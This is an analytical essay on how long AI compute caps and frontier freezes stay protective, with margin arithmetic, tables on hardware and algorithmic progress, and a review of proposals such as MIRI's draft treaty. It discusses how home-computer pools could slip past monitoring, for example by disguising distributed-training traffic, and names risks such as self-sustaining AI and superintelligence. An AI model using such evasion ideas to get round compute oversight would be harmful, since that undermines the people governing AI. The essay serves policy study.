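A compute cap stays meaningful for as long as nobody can train a dangerous model despite it. That can be much longer than it takes to match a capped run, because a dangerous model may need far more compute than the cap allows. If it needs a hundred times more, the margin adds about 18 years when hardware improves by 30% a year and algorithms don't improve. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the margin adds only 3.4 years. Slowing algorithmic research would therefore keep a cap meaningful for longer than almost any rule about hardware, though it may also be the hardest measure to enforce.

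### What a safety margin is worth in years

The uncovered hardware that one project can use grows by a factor of g each year, while the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of p. The project's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of g × p. Let M be the danger level divided by the cap. Once the project can match a capped run, it needs M times more effective compute to reach the danger level. That takes t more years, where

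(g p)^t = M

Solving for t gives

t = ln M / (ln g + ln p)

For a hundredfold margin, ln M is 4.61. If hardware grows 30% a year, ln g is 0.262, so the margin lasts 17.6 years without algorithmic progress. Threefold algorithmic progress each year adds 1.099 to the divisor and shortens that to 3.4 years. Scher and Thiergart cited the same two growth rates in 2024 when they warned that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to catch training at a fixed level of capability.

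The next table gives the years that a margin adds at the central freeze rate of 25%.

| Margin | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

A low cap has a larger margin, but a pool of home computers could use up part of it immediately. The central pool can complete 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, three times MIRI's cap. If the danger level is 10^27 FLOP, MIRI's thousandfold margin would last 31 years without algorithmic progress, but the pool starts about five years into it. That leaves 26 years, the same time the pool would need to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

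### Legal runs could become dangerous first

The cap itself matters only for developers who obey it. *The Closing Window* points out that better algorithms make small unmonitored clusters more capable and may also bring dangerous models within the legal limit. A developer who always trains exactly at the cap gains nothing from faster chips, so legal runs reach the danger level after ln M / ln p years.

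The table compares this with the central pool for three possible danger levels, measured with the methods of late 2026. It assumes that legal developers may use every new method.

| Danger level | p | Legal runs, cap of 10^24 | Legal runs, cap of 10^27 | Central pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 | 25 years | Already | 8.5 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 4.2 years | Already | 2.6 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 | 38 years | Already | 14 years |
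| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 6.3 years | Already | 4.4 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.2 | 51 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3 | 8.4 years | 2.1 years | 6.1 years |

The weak point of a strict cap is the hardware it doesn't cover. If the cap is instead a freeze at the frontier, legal training in monitored data centres becomes dangerous first in every row of the table, and home computers hardly matter. Inspectors could delay that danger by restricting which methods developers use, as the MIRI draft does with its list of approved techniques.

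### Do actors with more compute always stay ahead?

Aarne and Petrie argue that a treaty needs to govern only the moving frontier, because actors with more compute will stay ahead and can defend against weaker models. In their view, better algorithms do not change this, because a new training method helps the largest data centre as much as it helps a pool of home computers.

Frontier training stays ahead of the central pool as long as the frontier keeps moving. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 300 times as much compute as the central pool can supply in a year. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year and the pool grows by 25%, that ratio quadruples every year. Algorithmic progress doesn't change the ratio because both sides benefit from it.

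Freezing frontier runs at 10^27 FLOP reverses the trend. The lead then shrinks by a fifth each year, to about 34-fold after ten years, and disappears after 26. These figures assume that legal developers adopt new methods as quickly as lawbreakers do. If only lawbreakers adopted them, threefold yearly progress in methods would eliminate the lead in 4.4 years.

It also matters whether a lead protects anyone. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence exists. In other fields, defenders might win eventually but start too late. For example, they may one day secure all critical computer systems against AI attacks, but AI systems able to attack them will probably exist first.

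A freeze would help with the second kind of problem by giving defenders time to catch up. They would keep the existing models and most of the world's AI chips, which total roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, while the central pool has the speed of 100 H100s. Defenders could, for example, run those models at huge scale to find and repair software flaws, without new legal models creating new ways to attack.

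Successful defence raises the danger level. If defence raises it by a factor of d each year, the margin shrinks by a factor of g × p / d instead of g × p. If hardware grows 25% a year, defenders would have to raise the danger level by 50% a year at p = 1.2, and almost fourfold at p = 3, to keep the margin constant. Steady repair work might achieve the lower rate for cyberattacks. It is hard to see how older models could achieve even that rate against a superintelligence, the danger most of these treaties exist to prevent.

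### What each response would gain

Suppose the danger level is 10^27 FLOP with late-2026 methods. The central pool would reach it in 4.4 years at p = 3 and in 14 years at p = 1.2. A research ban that lowered p from 3 to 1.2 would delay that point by about ten years, and it would also change how much the other measures help.

| Response | Years gained at p = 1.2 | Years gained at p = 3 | Who bears the burden |
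|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap tenfold | None against the pool, 13 for legal runs | None against the pool, 2 for legal runs | Legal developers |
| Keep small sets of AI chips out of pools | Up to 1.7 | Up to 0.5 | Universities, small companies |
| Cut participation in pools by 90% | 5.7 | 1.7 | Organisers, or all internet users |
| Hold new consumer devices at today's speed | 15 | 0.5 | Everyone who buys a computer |
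| Lock half of the useful devices to approved software | 1.7 | 0.5 | Hobbyists, independent programmers |

Lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP would give legal training a larger margin without intruding on anyone's home. Developers could no longer train many modest models unless the treaty's technical body exempted them. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6 to preserve the two-year delay for a cluster working alone.

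**Shrinking the undeclared cluster.** A limit lowered to keep pace with algorithmic progress at p = 3 would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years and to one RTX 5090 gaming card after four. At p = 1.2, this would take 15 and 24 years. Small clusters also become easier to hide as chips use less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster of fixed speed would need a tenth of the electricity after five years.

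Registering small sets of chips would be cheaper than moving them all into monitored buildings. Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a registry costs little and would make stricter oversight easier later. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing time instead. Either measure would leave fewer AI chips available to a pool. The gain in the table assumes that 1% of all AI chips are in small sets and that the rules keep all of them out of the pool.

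**Limiting memory.** *The Closing Window* takes from Rahman's work on distributed training the idea of capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, so a cap at a quarter of that memory would reduce the limit to about 20 billion. Inspectors could check this easily, because a chip's memory is the same whichever number format its owner uses. But home computers already have far less memory than any plausible cap would allow, and the Pluralis run has shown that machines with little memory can still be used for training. A cap would also inconvenience people who run existing models legally.

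Internet providers could look for pools of consumer hardware by checking for traffic that resembles distributed training, though *The Closing Window* warns that skilled organisers might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably discover a large pool anyway. The MIRI draft would protect such whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Going after organisers seems a better use of effort than watching everyone's traffic, since a pool needs many members and any of them could report it.

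**Covering gaming cards.** Governments could register powerful gaming cards, stop shops from selling them or limit new ones to today's speed. A speed limit would take about five years to have its full effect, as owners replaced their older cards. If algorithms improve slowly, faster hardware accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute, and the limit would keep the cap meaningful for another 15 years. At p = 3, hardware accounts for only a sixth of that growth, and the limit would add only about six months while ending most progress in home computing.

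The MIRI draft allows a narrower approach. Scher and colleagues mention that its research office could later restrict work on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if such hardware threatened verification. Gaming cards could still become faster at drawing images. Separating graphics from AI training would be imperfect, though, because many games use the same matrix units to improve their pictures.

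Aarne and Petrie propose a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, so that more consumer devices would be as restricted as game consoles. The tax would cost most buyers little, since they only want to play games or use common applications, but people who write their own software would pay more.

New kinds of chips could keep a cap meaningful for longer. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that can run models but lack some operations needed to train them. Developing one would take at least two years. A capable state could probably get around the restriction, but ordinary owners would find that harder. Built-in meters that count FLOP would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that they need 18 months to four years of development and four more years to become common. At p = 3, the central pool would reach a danger level of 10^27 FLOP before then.

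The MIRI draft's research ban would mostly affect specialists, a far smaller group than owners of gaming cards. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend this ban only because they see no other way to make a cap last. American law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

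### Who could change the thresholds?

Any fixed cap becomes less protective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses that need further study, and refer readers to Sara Hooker's 2024 paper on the limitations of compute thresholds. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that officials may update it, but that the law contains no formula for updating it automatically. One group of advisers has recommended raising it to 10^26 because more and more models exceed it. A treaty meant to guard against a fixed level of danger would instead have to lower its cap.

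Under the MIRI draft, the director's 30-day emergency power over the cluster limit also covers the training caps and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lasts longer than 30 days only if the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. The technical body proposes less urgent changes, which either country can block.

Besides testing models trained in the supervised band, the technical body would watch for new ways of using old models, such as better prompts, that can raise their performance without further training. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, though Scher and colleagues think this interval might need to be shorter. If hardware grows 25% a year, a pool's effective compute would grow about 3.4-fold in three years at p = 1.2 and 53-fold at p = 3.

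The vetoes protect the caps against the kind of commercial pressure that repeatedly raised the old export limits. They also make the caps hard to tighten, because if the countries disagree, the old cap stays in force while its margin shrinks. A treaty could reverse this default by lowering its cap every year unless both countries agreed to stop. Preserving the margin for legal runs would require lowering the cap by 17% a year at p = 1.2 and by two thirds a year at p = 3.

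Aarne and Petrie expect limits to both rise and fall. Governments might allow larger unmonitored clusters if oversight worked well or if defences had made some capabilities less dangerous. But if a country could produce its own chips, no technical mechanism could hold it to an agreed threshold, so members would have to keep renegotiating.

### Which losses could governments undo?

Governments would have time to correct some failures but not others. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse each one.

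| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including longer thinking by existing models; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of an AI that can sustain itself |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
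| Reversible | Sabotage of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ranking is a judgement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A government can lower a cluster limit next year if this year's proves too high, but it cannot make people forget a published training method. Research restrictions therefore have to come early to be worth much, while many hardware rules can wait.

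Growth in consumer hardware is easier to reverse than progress in algorithms, because hardware wears out. If every gaming card lasted exactly five years and sales stopped today, about a third of the stock's total computing speed would remain after four years. Owners would presumably keep their old cards running for longer than five years, but the stock would still shrink.

Governments might not know when they were running out of time. Barnett sees no clear point of no return for any of these developments, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it. He therefore recommends acting early.

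### Objections to controlling personal hardware

Aarne and Petrie think exempting consumer graphics cards is better than regulating them. Rules for new cards would cost money and restrict trade, while criminals could keep using old cards, so police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with them anyway. Governments could instead make reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling, for instance by asking randomly chosen distributors to show that they had sold cards to ordinary customers.

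This argument is convincing for the first few years of a treaty. It weakens in a freeze that lasts decades, because by then nearly all of today's cards will have failed and the stock will consist of new ones. Aarne and Petrie also assume that small actors could not get powerful models to modify, but anyone can already download dozens of strong ones.

Privacy is a harder objection. Scher and Thiergart warn that covering home hardware could infringe people's rights, especially if inspectors had to rerun parts of people's work to check it. Scher and colleagues also object to monitoring home computers, and would restrict research early so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. If those restrictions failed, they would have to choose between a result they consider catastrophic and surveillance they oppose.

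Rules for manufacturers avoid the need for inspecting people's homes, because a limit on a computer's speed or a locked operating system can be built in at the factory. Owners still lose some freedom to use a general-purpose computer for things that no government or company has approved in advance. Such rules could also outlast their purpose, or help a government that wanted to control what people publish.

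Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would let governments centralise AI hardware and track researchers, and that a government could abuse these powers. But they argue that the alternative is worse for liberty, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument will be less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely without a treaty, since the agreement would definitely reduce freedom to prevent a loss that is only speculative.

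Under a strict cap, there is a strong case for leaving personal hardware uncontrolled while algorithms improve quickly, because controlling it would gain only months. The case is weaker if a research ban succeeds, because hardware then becomes the main source of growth and holding it back could gain more than a decade. But a successful ban would also give governments perhaps 14 years before the central pool reached a danger level of 10^27 FLOP, so they could wait to decide whether to control personal hardware.

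### Compute overhang

A treaty may also end, either because governments decide they can build superintelligence safely or because a major country leaves. Hardware and methods that improved during the freeze would then be available for training all at once. This accumulated potential, called compute overhang, could make progress after the freeze more abrupt than if there had been no freeze.

If a freeze at the frontier lasts ten years and chips improve by 25% a year, the same spending buys 9.3 times as much computing speed at the end. If algorithms also become 1.2 times as efficient each year (p = 1.2), they end up 6.2 times as efficient, and the largest run could have about 58 times as much effective compute as before the freeze. Developers would have gained that much in a year and a half at the earlier pace, when compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold each year. At p = 2,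 the gain is about 9,500-fold, or 3.4 years of progress at that pace.

So the freeze would still have delayed AI by more than six years in either case. But developers might make the whole jump in a single training run lasting a few months, with no intermediate models to test. They could do this only if they already owned the new chips, which they might well if demand for running existing models had kept them buying. Otherwise they would have to order the chips first, and the jump would be more gradual.

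When a treaty with a lower cap ends, the jump in training compute overstates the added danger. If the treaty had held training at 10^24 FLOP, its end would immediately allow runs a thousand times larger, but the first of those would mostly repeat what developers had achieved before the freeze. The added danger comes from going beyond the old frontier, and it depends on how much chips and algorithms improved during the freeze.

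The MIRI draft would keep the overhang small by limiting production of AI chips and banning research on better ones. Some overhang would remain because phone and gaming chips would continue to improve, and a manufacturer could use the same production process for AI chips soon after the treaty ended.

To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues discuss stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or keep important data centres in third countries. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would be safer than either, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and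 colleagues decided against this because it would also end the useful work that AI chips do.

If the treaty ended by agreement, governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap in steps. They might allow a tenfold increase, then test the resulting models before allowing the next. Compute outside the treaty would keep growing during those tests, so each step would have to keep the cap above the largest training run that someone could carry out illegally by pooling that compute.
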